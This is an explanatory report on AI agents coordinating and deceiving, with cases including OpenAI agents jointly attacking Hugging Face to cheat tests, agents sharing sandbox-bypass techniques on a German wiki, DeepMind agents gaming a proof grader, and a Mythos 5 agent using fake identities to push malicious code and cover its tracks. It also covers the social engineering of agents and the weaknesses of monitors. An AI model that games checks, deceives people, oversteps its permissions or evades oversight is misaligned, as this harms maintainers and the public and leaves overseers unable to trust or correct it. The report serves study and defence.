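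### The few that held back

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task and sometimes asked whether it was ethical. METR found that this very rarely changed what they did. One agent worked out that another was uploading malicious files and decided to stay away entirely. Another kept using stolen credentials but refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because it saw a serious ethical risk.

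In a third case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". 38148C vetoed the email on the grounds that it would be social engineering, and the agent complied. 38148C was apparently the same agent that had found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face, so it seems to have considered a break-in acceptable but not a polite email. The case also shows that peers could restrain an agent if it asked them and one of them objected.

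No agent warned a human. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. One thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and another noted that it had no user to notify. Some agents instead raised the alarm on the message board, where their warnings went to the same group of agents that was causing the problem.

Most of the agents that organised the attack stopped before they could see whether their plan would work. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside had ended their runs. All eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

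### A forgotten German wiki

Another group of OpenAI's agents had met on the public internet some weeks earlier, using DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to Reuters, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd discovered the group in late August 2026 while looking for signs of unauthorised activity by agents.

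The agents were supposed to look things up on the web without writing anything there. In *Import AI 472*, Clark quotes the discoverers' account of what the agents did with the wiki: "They asked for answers, pooled results, and shared techniques for bypassing their restrictions." According to tbreak, the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. In June the number of posts rose sharply and agents began to address one another. Activity then plummeted within a day, which is why the discoverers believe that OpenAI had found out and stepped in.

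Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the wiki's roughly 18,000 posts came from 3,700 self-chosen names, or about five posts per name. On the Hugging Face board, the average was nearly 60 messages and files per agent. One agent may have used several names on the wiki, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that most wiki visitors stayed only briefly. Knowledge could still build up on the wiki because, as noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* notes, agents left instructions there for whoever came next.

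The same article calls the wiki a focal point and "not a consciousness". A focal point is a place where people meet without having agreed to, because each expects the others to think of it too. The term may make the agents' choice sound cleverer than it was. Slade Byrd told Fortune (2026) that the agents "tried a variety of venues", and Reuters reported at least ten more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding others. If agents left messages in many places, some of those places would attract a crowd even if no agent had predicted where the others would go. The store inside OpenAI had also held one busy board and at least one quieter one.

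It is much clearer who wrote these posts than who wrote the manifestos on Moltbook. Anyone could have claimed on the wiki to be an OpenAI agent, but about 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI often uses, and OpenAI has acknowledged what it calls the "wiki incident". A spokesperson told Reuters that the incident was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and did not belong in the report on it, and that OpenAI had disclosed relevant incidents in good faith. The company later said that a wider review had found nothing as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face attack.

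### A swarm that split over cheating

Google DeepMind gave its agents channels to talk on, so they didn't need to improvise any. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues gave 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, and published the results on 3 September 2026, according to tbreak. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the researchers told the agents to collaborate through a public board, direct messages and a shared library. The software added every proof that passed the automatic grader to the library. The researchers forbade any attempt to bypass verification and warned that it would earn zero credit. The first agent to submit an accepted proof for a problem claimed that problem permanently.

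After 57 minutes the agents had solved 37 problems honestly. Then an agent called prover-theta discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that the statement became trivially true, and that the grader would accept this as a proof. In the next 27 minutes, agents "solved" the other 34 problems in the same way. The trick could spread without anyone promoting it, because the software put each fake proof in the library, where agents looking for good techniques found it and worked out how it worked. Messages between agents then spread it further.

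Clark gives the study's breakdown of the swarm:

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the trick despite the ban |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused, and protested or reported it |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs until no problems were left |

Cheating was more common among agents that had the choice than the headline figure of 14% suggests. Of the 38 agents that knew about the trick, 14 used it (37%) and 24 protested (63%). These shares come from a single run. The Next Web says the behaviour appeared again in independent runs but doesn't give figures for those runs.

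No one recruited the agents that turned to cheating. One saw in the library that fake proofs were passing and concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others kept losing problems to cheating agents while they worked on honest proofs, and decided that the rules only put them at a disadvantage.

The protesters used several tactics. Prover-beta checked the library, told other agents that the proofs were fake, demanded disqualifications and stopped proving theorems until somebody restored order. Prover-rho confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a report and left. Prover-phi asked the organisers to take away the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems.

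None of this stopped the cheating, because the protesters had no power to act. Their reports went to a feedback channel that nobody read during the run, and no agent could challenge an accepted proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. The problems also ran out quickly, after which a warning was of little use. In *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, skybrian quotes the paper's account of the unaware agents, who eventually returned with proofs or asked for new problems, found none left, and either kept checking forever or quit. The boycott may even have helped the cheats by leaving them with fewer honest competitors.

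Paglieri and colleagues draw on Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities look after shared resources, and recommend penalties that increase gradually and ways to settle disputes. That could have worked here, where protesters outnumbered cheats by 24 to 14. But if cheats were the majority, they could use the same powers to strike out honest work. On the Hugging Face board, agents already had a working veto, and they used it mainly to keep their own projects in order.

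The set-up may also have encouraged the protest. The agents' instructions forbade cheating, and the researchers had described the feedback channel as the place to report bugs and grievances. Prover-phi also guessed that the problems were there to test its alignment. The Next Web stresses, however, that nobody had asked the agents to police one another, conduct audits or organise boycotts. An experiment without a complaints channel would show how many agents object when nothing in the set-up prompts them to.

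### What the three groups had in common

| | Hugging Face board | German wiki | DeepMind swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Improvised | Improvised | Provided |
| Obstacle | Tasks that were impossible as set | A timed test | Conjectures that were hard to prove |
| What spread | Ways to cheat, tools, assignments | Answers, ways around restrictions | One trick |
| Did one agent's success cost another? | No | Apparently not | Yes |

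In each case, an agent that was stuck could immediately benefit from something another agent had found. OpenAI's agents could also share what they found without lowering their own scores. The DeepMind agents competed for every problem, but the trick still spread because the software published it for them. A group of agents can therefore converge on the same misconduct even when its members aren't trying to help each other.

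Agents with conflicting goals can work against one another. Anderson describes an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on the same code but told them to translate it into different programming languages. They often tried to stop one another, sometimes with increasingly aggressive malware. The experiment used a different company's model, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports the view that OpenAI's agents formed a group because they had the same goal, not because agents have a general urge to band together.

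Anthropic has also found that agents still have trouble treating each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This was partly true of the agents on the Hugging Face board, who quickly formed a loose hierarchy of coordinators, owners and recruits, but some still duplicated or overwrote each other's work.

### Whether the agents had learned to take orders

Another explanation is that OpenAI's agents cooperated because the company had trained them to. According to METR, one researcher noted that agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and that this could account for their behaviour. The terms of the investigation didn't allow METR to pursue this explanation. Anderson reports that OpenAI considers such training an important cause. In the training he describes, one agent, the orchestrator, hands out tasks, and others learn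 to carry them out.

To an agent with this background, an assignment from PHASEONE[big] would look much like a legitimate order. That would explain why agents accepted work from strangers so readily, and why one recruit wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." This explanation fits the recruits better than the attack as a whole, since only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. It also doesn't explain why agents looked for a way to cheat, which they did before they had found anyone to obey.

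Evidence from other companies doesn't settle which explanation is right. Anderson also reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. He thinks Anthropic probably trains its agents in a similar way, so this case fits both explanations. DeepMind's agents were explicitly told to collaborate, yet most of those that discovered the cheating refused to go along with it.

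How worrying this is depends on the cause. If agents defer to other agents because of one type of training, a developer can change that training, for example by teaching agents to check who is giving an order. But if agents learn that banding together helps them get past obstacles, any training that rewards results could produce the same habit. OpenAI could investigate this by giving the same impossible tasks to versions of the model from before and after the collaborative training, and counting how often each accepts an assignment from an unfamiliar agent.

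### Whether the "collective" was an ideology

The agents on the Hugging Face board had an in-group. They called one another peers, wrote about saving hundreds, and sometimes gave up their own runs. In a human movement, talk of sacrifice for the group would be a warning sign.

Berger's definition of extremism also requires an out-group toward which hostility is necessary, and the board had none. Its main opponent was an automated scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from humans, and reported no expressions of hatred for people or for Hugging Face. The harm to Hugging Face was real, but it was a means to an end. PHASEONE[big] had hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test programs, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found none. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, however, so it may have run out of budget.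 An extremist would still have seen hostility as necessary, whatever the agents found.

The case for calling this an ideology is stronger if the word is used more loosely, to mean a set of shared beliefs about what members owe the group. Many agents acted as though useful discoveries belonged to everyone and promises to the board were binding. Some conventions also outlasted the agents that made them. After 13 July, a new wave of agents came across the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. But the reasons recruits gave for their sacrifices were mostly about budgets and scores. They weighed a run that seemed worthless against information that others could use, which requires little more than a mild preference for helping.

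Anderson expects that such groups will tend to adopt ambitious goals, because an agent with a large aim has more reason to recruit helpers. He considers the Hugging Face attack mixed evidence for this. The methods grew much more ambitious over four days, but the aim was still to pass a test.

Many of the lines about peers and altruism attributed to the agents are METR's paraphrases, because OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of their reasoning. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading of the transcripts, because there was too much text for three people. METR warns that these AI readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and that they may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

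Researchers could check this directly, without relying on anyone's interpretation of these words. They could rebuild the board in a sealed environment, let a group form, and then tell its members that the scorer doesn't read transcripts and will accept the flags they already have. Agents that cared only about the test should submit their flags and stop. If many stayed to recruit others and continue the attack, the collective would have become a goal in itself.

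## How agents deceive and pressure other agents and people

The recruiters on the Hugging Face message board pressed other agents to give up their runs, but they seem to have believed their own arguments. In other cases, people have deliberately misled agents with false identities, invented emergencies and appeals to guilt, and the agents have passed some of these falsehoods on. Fewer cases are known of an agent deceiving or attacking a person without being asked. The clearest comes from a British government test in July 2026, in which an agent invented several people to persuade a software developer to accept malicious code.

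### Identity, evidence and permission

In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) defines synthetic social engineering as the deliberate use of misleading communication, evidence or interaction to exploit an AI agent's responses to social cues, so that the agent departs from its authorized objectives. A social cue is anything that invites trust or compliance, such as an official title, apparent agreement among several sources or a reminder of a promise. "Synthetic" refers to the target, so the deceiver can be a person, a script or another agent.

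An attempt counts even if the target refuses, but the deceiver must have meant to mislead. The definition therefore excludes the sincere recruiters on the message board and an agent that passes on a false report in good faith.

Boots separates three questions that a single message can blur together: who is speaking (identity), what supports the claim (evidence) and whether the user has allowed the requested action (authorization). Suppose a company's agent is preparing a brief about an event. Another service introduces itself as the verification coordinator, says the brief has been checked and asks the agent to publish it immediately. Even if the service is what it claims to be, it may have no record to support the figures, and the company may have approved only a draft.

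Evidence is especially hard to judge when several sources agree. Suppose one service claims, without checking, that the equipment for an event is available. Three honest publishers each summarize the claim, and a coordinating agent then finds three reputable sources in agreement. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) counts them as a single root of evidence, because all three depend on the same assertion.

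A short calculation shows how much this matters. Say the coordinator starts out 50% sure that the equipment is available. A real check would confirm it 80% of the time if the equipment is there and 20% of the time if it isn't. After n independent checks that all confirm it, the probability that the equipment is available is

P = 0.8ⁿ / (0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ)

One check raises the probability to 80%, and three raise it to 98%. Three summaries of one check leave it at 80%. In the example nobody checked anything, so the probability should stay at 50% however many publishers repeat the claim.

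### Tests on a small model

Boots tested these ideas in two simulations, published in October and November 2026. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and prepared briefs about fictional events or resources. A separate agent was assigned to mislead them. Trusted software kept the true records and the user's permissions and blocked every action the user hadn't approved, so Boots could count improper requests without letting them succeed. The October study has 1,260 test episodes, and the November study has 1,080 test units, many of them in networks of twelve agents.

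| What Boots changed | What Boots measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several publishers instead of one, all relying on the same source | False claims marked as verified | 75.0% | 78.3% |
| Public reports in addition to private messages | Agents that broke a rule on evidence or permission | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Corrections that also named the reports relying on the false source | Decisions that stayed invalid | 14.4% | 8.1% |
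| A reminder of an earlier agreement (October study) | Requests for an unapproved action | 43.3% | 96.7% |

Adding publishers made almost no difference, but the agents already did so badly with one publisher that they had little room to do worse. With one publisher, they marked the false claim as verified in all 30 event tasks, so errors could increase only in the 30 resource tasks, where they went from 15 to 17. Agents in both conditions saw three reports and a record of where each came from. A deceiver who repeated the claim more often or hid its common origin might have more success.

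The result for public reports has a similar weakness. In each condition, 132 of 330 agents broke a rule, but agents could always spread the false claim through private messages without publishing it. The measure also counted requests for unapproved actions. In the correction experiment, which used the same kind of network, all 90 coordinators made such a request. If they did so here too, they account for 90 of the 132 violations in each condition. The extra public reports went to these same coordinators, so they could hardly have raised the count. However, 21 of the 90 public reports contained false values marked as verified, and other agents could have reused those values later.

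Every agent received a correction saying that the original source had not established its claim. In one condition, the correction also named the later reports that relied on that source. Of 83 decisions that were invalid at the start, agents repaired 31 after the plain correction and 54 after the detailed one. Of 63 faulty reports, they repaired 16 and 36, respectively. The detailed correction was longer, which may explain part of the benefit. A correction that listed the same number of unrelated reports would control for this. The benefit was smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when Boots added a reminder to check permissions.

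None of the corrections stopped the coordinators from asking for actions the user hadn't approved, but the deception may have contributed little to this. In matching runs without misleading material, the agents got every factual decision right but completed the whole task safely only 75.3% of the time. If a model often oversteps its permissions without being attacked, researchers can't tell how much of the overstepping an attacker causes.

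The largest effect comes from the October study, in which an agent agreed to prepare a cited brief and another service later asked it to release the brief externally. When the service appealed to the earlier agreement, 58 of 60 agents requested the unapproved release, compared with 26 of 60 without the appeal. But the message without the appeal instead asked the agent to review the proposal "on its merits", which may have made agents more careful. With no earlier conversation, all 60 requested the release. The appeal may therefore have cancelled caution that came from that sentence or the earlier agreement, and may not have made agents more willing to comply. Testing a message with neither the appeal nor the "on its merits" sentence would help to settle this.

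The same study tested two defences. Showing agents where each report came from raised the share that broke a rule from 47.5% to 76.25%, perhaps because this made the reports look more trustworthy. Telling agents to check both the evidence and their permissions, and giving them the results of a trusted check, lowered the share to 15%.

### Urgency, guilt and false owners

Boots's agents followed a fixed sequence of exchanges. Shapira and colleagues ran agents on stronger models and gave them memories and real email accounts, and researchers could pressure them for hours. These agents failed in how they handled identity, evidence and permission, and Boots's framework helps distinguish these failures.

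A researcher changed a Discord display name to match that of Chris, the owner of an agent called Ash. In a channel where the two had already talked, Ash noticed that the account's ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel. Ash had no record of the earlier exchange there and accepted the name as proof of identity. It deleted its own memory and configuration files and gave the impostor administrative access.

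Other researchers got around Ash's permission limits without pretending to be its owner. One blamed Ash for a technical fault and insisted that time was running out. Ash handed over a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email containing it.

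People could pressure an agent through guilt as well as urgency. The agent Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and when it tried to make amends, one of them rejected every remedy as inadequate. Ash removed the names from its memory files and then agreed to leave the server. It refused to delete its memory file entirely, and it decided to stay as soon as Chris intervened. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this kind of pressure worked because models are trained to respond helpfully to distress.

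Two agents called Doug and Mira resisted an impostor, but their reasoning was poor. A researcher emailed them claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said that someone had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents suspected a trick and refused. To make sure, they messaged the Discord account and got a reply confirming that it was Andy's, but a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further confirmation, although both had relied on the same account.

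In some cases, deception spread from one agent to others. A researcher, Negev, persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the server in an online document that Negev could edit. Negev later added "holidays" with special instructions, one of which told Ash to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused such instructions about half the time, but each time Negev reworded them until it complied. It sent manipulative emails to another agent, Flux. Ash also shared the constitution with Jarvis, which neither Negev nor the document had told it to do, and this extended Negev's reach.

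In another case, an agent came closer to spreading an extremist narrative. A researcher posing as Chris told the agent, Ash, that someone named Haman Harasha was trying to harm him and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. (Haman is the villain of the biblical Book of Esther.) Ash emailed its contacts, and worried recipients began to reply within minutes. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, but its account was suspended. A human supplied the story, so the case is close to scripted, but it still shows that an agent can circulate such a claim widely without checking it.

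Agents could also spread caution. Doug warned Mira that a researcher had made the same suspicious requests of both of them, and Mira promised to stop complying. The team found no record of the promise in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted. In another test, an agent decoded a disguised message, recognised that it would harm other agents and declined to broadcast it.

These are individual cases from a study designed to find failures, so they can't show how often agents give in. A person began every case of deception. The team also let strangers talk to agents directly, which OpenClaw advises against. Ash and Jarvis ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but researchers used different tactics on each, so the results are not a fair comparison of the models.

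### Misleading posts on Moltbook

On a public forum, a deceiver can try thousands of agents at once. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, examined 228,684 Moltbook posts from late January to mid-February. A language model labelled 18.28% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious:

| Label | Share of all posts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.7% | Insults, harassment and hate speech |
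| Manipulative | 12.88% | Covert pressure, false authority, urgency, anti-human rhetoric |
| Malicious | 1.48% | Scams, theft of passwords and keys, harmful software |
| Harmful, no further label | 0.22% | – |

Most of the total comes from the manipulative category, which is the least reliable. When specialists reviewed a sample, they disagreed with the model most often about these posts, and the company warns that the category may include too much. Without this category, the harmful share falls to about 5%. Zerhoudi and colleagues, using a cruder automatic method, put the harmful share at 27.6% of posts and comments.

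The malicious posts are better evidence of social engineering because a security specialist also checked them by hand. The company sorted them into 74 classes. Some offered free access to an AI model through a server that could read everything the agent sent. Others invited agents to join a project by running a command, without explaining what it did, and some asked agents for their secret keys. Many of these posts appeared in ordinary discussions about tools and trading, where an agent looking for help might find them.

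Two campaigns on 31 January produced 7,179 posts, all from accounts named Hackerclaw and thehackerman. The larger campaign was the "No more humans" spam, and 4,999 of its posts appeared within one minute, at 16:06 UTC. One spammer therefore seems to have caused most of the surge of hostile posts in that hour. The other campaign sent 1,884 posts that began with a friendly greeting and included a fake system instruction telling agents to upvote posts and follow accounts.

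10a Labs concludes from the pattern of posting that a single operator probably controlled both accounts and posted through a program. Nobody has identified the operator. Moltbook had not yet added a test to keep out such programs, and 10a Labs found that people could get around the one it added later. The greeting campaign is a clear attempt to deceive agents, but it was probably scripted. It is unknown whether it worked, because the study measured what agents could have read, not what they did afterwards.

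### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the popular Python charting library matplotlib, after he turned down its work. Willison (2026) reports that a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a pull request (a proposed code change) that offered a minor gain in speed. Shambaugh closed it, and the account responded with a link to a blog post it had published about him.

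According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*, the agent's post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and claimed he had rejected the code because he didn't want contributions from AI agents. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, had researched his background and attacked his character.

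The request, the rejection and the hostile post are well documented, but it is less certain who decided to write the post. Shambaugh described the agent as fully autonomous, and Willison thought it was running on OpenClaw, but 404 Media called it an "alleged" AI agent. An owner could have asked for the attack, written a persona that encouraged the agent to fight back, or asked only for useful contributions to software projects, in which case the attack was unrequested. The exchange on GitHub would look the same in each case.

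The post put pressure on Shambaugh, whether or not it contained lies. It might have pushed him to reopen the request, or made other volunteers more reluctant to reject an agent's code. A maintainer's approval is valuable to an attacker because it lets a stranger's code into software that many people run.

### The invented reviewers

In July 2026, an agent tried to get such a permission by deception during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran seven models 122 times and found 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. If no other model was involved, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%).

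The most serious actions came mainly from one Mythos 5 agent, which tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve its pull request. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

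The agent also tried to get other people or their AI coding tools to run harmful code by sending them messages and files directly. One recipient was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Several people seemed to support the change, but the maintainer was seeing fake identities all run by one agent. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. It exploits the same weakness as Boots's example of three publishers copying one source, though Boots would treat it more seriously than honest copying.

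Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of the agent trying to complete its task. AISI had also made mistakes in some runs, so the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. OpenAI's agents faced a similar obstacle before they attacked Hugging Face. But an impossible task can't be the whole explanation, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

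The test conditions made the behaviour easier. AISI gave the agents open internet access, switched off filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity, and did not tell them to avoid social engineering. It reported no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The matplotlib case may be a milder example from ordinary use, but only if the agent acted without its owner's direction.

It is also uncertain whether the agent knew that its targets were real, according to the institute's technical report, which Willison quotes. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it might have seen the false identities as a legitimate move in a game. It could have hidden its tracks as part of that game or to fool a real person, and the danger to the maintainer was the same either way.

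The published details come from the institute that ran the test. According to Cyber Daily, the institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the institute declined the magazine's interview requests but planned an independent review by METR.

### How persuasive a model can be

AI systems can be very persuasive, even though the maintainer refused. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI systems with people in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts could choose their topics, do research, practise for hours and compete for bonuses of £1,000.

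Speed and volume seem to explain much of the advantage. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. An agent on the internet usually has no such limits. It can answer every objection within seconds and hold many conversations at once.

Changing someone's opinion in a conversation is different from getting malicious code approved. A maintainer can read the code, test it or ignore the argument. The participants in the experiments had no comparable way to check the claims they heard. The results are therefore more worrying for scams and political influence than for projects with careful reviewers. A tired volunteer who relies on other people's comments would be more vulnerable than a careful reviewer.

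Agents can also persuade without using false facts. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a chatbot's claims passed the researchers' threshold for accuracy, and the chatbot became less persuasive when it disclosed that it was trying to persuade. This suggests that an agent can gain an advantage by hiding its purpose even if every fact it gives is true. The invented reviewers hid both their purpose and their common origin.

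### From single acts to a campaign

A sustained campaign would require several agents to pursue the same deceptive aim, keep going when a target refuses, and apply what they learn from one attempt to the next. The posts by Hackerclaw and thehackerman were numerous enough for a campaign, but probably came from one person using a script. In the matplotlib case, one account published an attack on one person after one rejection.

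The agent in the AISI test came closer. It used several identities, adapted when someone challenged it and tried more than one way to reach its targets. The unauthorized activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. But the reviewers it invented were not a network of agents, since they all depended on a single run and could do nothing once the institute ended it. The agent's only goal was also to solve its challenge, so it would have had no reason to keep deceiving the maintainer after it succeeded.

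In the influence campaigns that developers have caught, people set the long-term goal. Agents might get one from a legitimate task with no natural end, such as increasing the number of projects that use a piece of software. They would have another maintainer to win over for each new project, and could reuse a trick that had worked before. The owner would not have requested such a campaign if they had asked only for wider use and the agents had added the deception.

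The same test showed one way deception could outlast a single agent. One of the agents that used GitHub to coordinate across runs left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI did not report that the later agents deceived the same maintainer. But a new agent that takes over an established false identity doesn't have to build a reputation, and it can continue the first agent's work without ever exchanging a message with it.

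## How spreading views and hidden coordination could be detected

A filter that checked the invented reviewers' comments one at a time might have found nothing wrong, because each could have been a polite remark about code. The deception was that one agent ran all the accounts. Other kinds of monitoring might have detected this, but they can miss things too. Researchers have tested them mainly on spam, wrong answers and political campaigns, so it is unclear how well they would detect an extremist ideology spreading among agents.

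| Kind of monitoring | Data it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Message classifier | The text of a message | A label such as "toxic", or a score |
| Repeated questionnaire | An agent's answers to the same questions over time | The change from the agent's baseline |
| Network measures | Which account did what, and when | Pairs or groups of accounts that act unusually alike |
| Provenance record | The origin of each claim | The number of independent sources behind a claim |
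| Permission check | The requested action and what the user has allowed | Approval or refusal |

### Messages that look harmless alone

A message classifier is a program, often a language model, that reads a message and labels it. It works best when the message itself is harmful, such as an insult or a request for a password. Hackerclaw's thousands of "No more humans" posts on Moltbook would be easy to catch. Covert pressure is harder to detect, even for a language model, as the disputed labels in the 10a Labs study showed.

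Ideology may be even harder to detect, because Berger defines extremism by what a belief requires, not by how angrily someone expresses it. A classifier trained on insults could flag a rude complaint about spam but miss a calm essay arguing that agents can't survive alongside humans. Developers could train a classifier to detect the claim that one group must harm another to survive, but it would still miss harmless-looking notes like those in the workload study.

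Monitors also need to search for the words agents use. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed 13,692 edits to the German wiki where OpenAI's agents had met. A first filter searched for ordinary communication words, such as "message", "reply" and "contact", and found 33 edits. The count stayed at 33 when Murtuza added 3,175 more edits, including those to the front page, where some of the agents' best-known messages had appeared. Murtuza found this suspicious and read the raw text. The agents wrote about "relays", "cohorts" and numbered rounds, and often signed their messages. A filter rebuilt around this vocabulary found 4,320 edits, 32% of the total.

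Murtuza then checked 132 of the flagged edits, and each contained at least one of the more reliable terms. This is only modestly reassuring, because the filter had selected edits by such terms, and the check covered none of the edits it had passed over. Still, the difference between 33 and 4,320 shows the risk of writing a word list before seeing how a group of agents talks.

Most entries on the Hugging Face message board meant nothing by themselves. Of the approximately 1.2 million that METR analysed, the vast majority were fragments of roughly 6,000 files, each spread over hundreds or thousands of entries. The 63,000 or so ordinary messages were in a dense shorthand that the investigators found hard to interpret without a lot of context. A classifier would need the same context, so someone would first have to work out which messages belonged together, and the work would grow with the amount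 of text.

Detectors of machine-written text are little help on a forum for agents, where nearly all text is machine-written. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that even on ordinary social media, these detectors assess individual messages rather than coordination, and have limited reliability on short posts in several languages. In a simulation called BotSim, bot detectors trained on traditional datasets lost accuracy when language models ran the bots.

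### Asking the same questions again

A questionnaire can detect a change in an agent's views before the agent expresses it in a message. The monitor asks the same questions several times before deployment to learn how much the answers normally vary, then asks them again later. Seckin and colleagues took such a baseline before trying to radicalize their targets.

Suppose an agent rates the statement "Our group can't be safe unless we act against another group" from 1 to 7, with a baseline average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The monitor averages the agent's answers to four differently worded versions, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.5/√4 = 0.25 if the answers vary independently. An alarm set three standard deviations above the baseline would go off at 2.75. If the averages follow a normal distribution, an agent whose view hasn't changed will exceed this threshold about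 0.13% of the time. In a population of 10,000 agents, that is about 13 false alarms per survey.

Averaging over the whole population would avoid these false alarms, but it could hide a shift in a small group. If five agents out of 100 move from 2 to 7, the average rises only from 2.0 to 2.25. Monitors therefore need to look at the most extreme answers as well as the average.

A more basic problem is that an agent may answer differently when tested. An agent that recognises a safety questionnaire, as some in the workload study seemed to, may give the answer its developers would want. Even an agent that doesn't recognise the test may answer differently, because its response depends on everything in its context. If the monitor asks in a fresh session, the messages from other agents are missing, along with any effect they had. If it asks during the agent's work, the questions enter the context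 and may change what the agent does next.

Software can avoid the second problem by copying the agent's whole context and questioning the copy instead of the original. The copy could still recognise the test, so monitors can compare its answers with the choices the agent makes in ordinary work, such as whether it treats requests from two groups of users equally. If an agent gives moderate answers but consistently treats one group worse, its behaviour is the better guide to what it will do.

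Questioning agents separately also misses preferences that appear only in a group, like the favoured letter in the naming game, so a safety test for a population has to let the agents interact. Researchers could start the population with different majorities, add a few persistent agents, then remove them and see whether the group returns to its earlier position. They would need many runs, because agents in one run influence one another and a single unusual event can decide the outcome.

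### Accounts that act alike

Network measures track how groups of accounts behave, regardless of what each agent believes. A typical program compares every pair of accounts by the timing of their actions, their wording or the posts they re-share. It then links the most similar pairs and searches for clusters. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a central assumption of these methods is that legitimate users act with some individuality.

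Teams of agents often behave alike for innocent reasons. Ten customer service agents may share the same model and instructions, run on the same schedule and read the same feed. They will then write similar replies to the same posts within minutes. The campaigners that Orlando and colleagues simulated wrote much more alike than the ordinary users did, but some of that similarity may come from their shared instructions. A team with identical instructions to discuss recipes might look just as coordinated.

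In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for synchronised activity on Moltbook over 30 days. They counted an episode of coordination whenever at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same post within ten minutes. They found 5,479 episodes, which on average involved nearly nine agents and lasted about four minutes. First comments on Moltbook often arrived within a minute, so many of these episodes could be agents reacting separately to a new post. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that coordination can be harmless and that they have no verified labels showing which agents were manipulating others.

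The paper also reports that coordinated posts received 506% more comments and upvotes in their first five days than similar posts without an episode. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because a post needed a burst of comments or upvotes to count as coordinated. Leaving out accounts linked to the platform's own systems reduced the figure to 365%. The claim that coordinated posts also appeared more often in feeds is harder to assess. The paper reports that 87% of them appeared at least once, which would be about 4,800 posts, but the data contain only 3,100 sightings.

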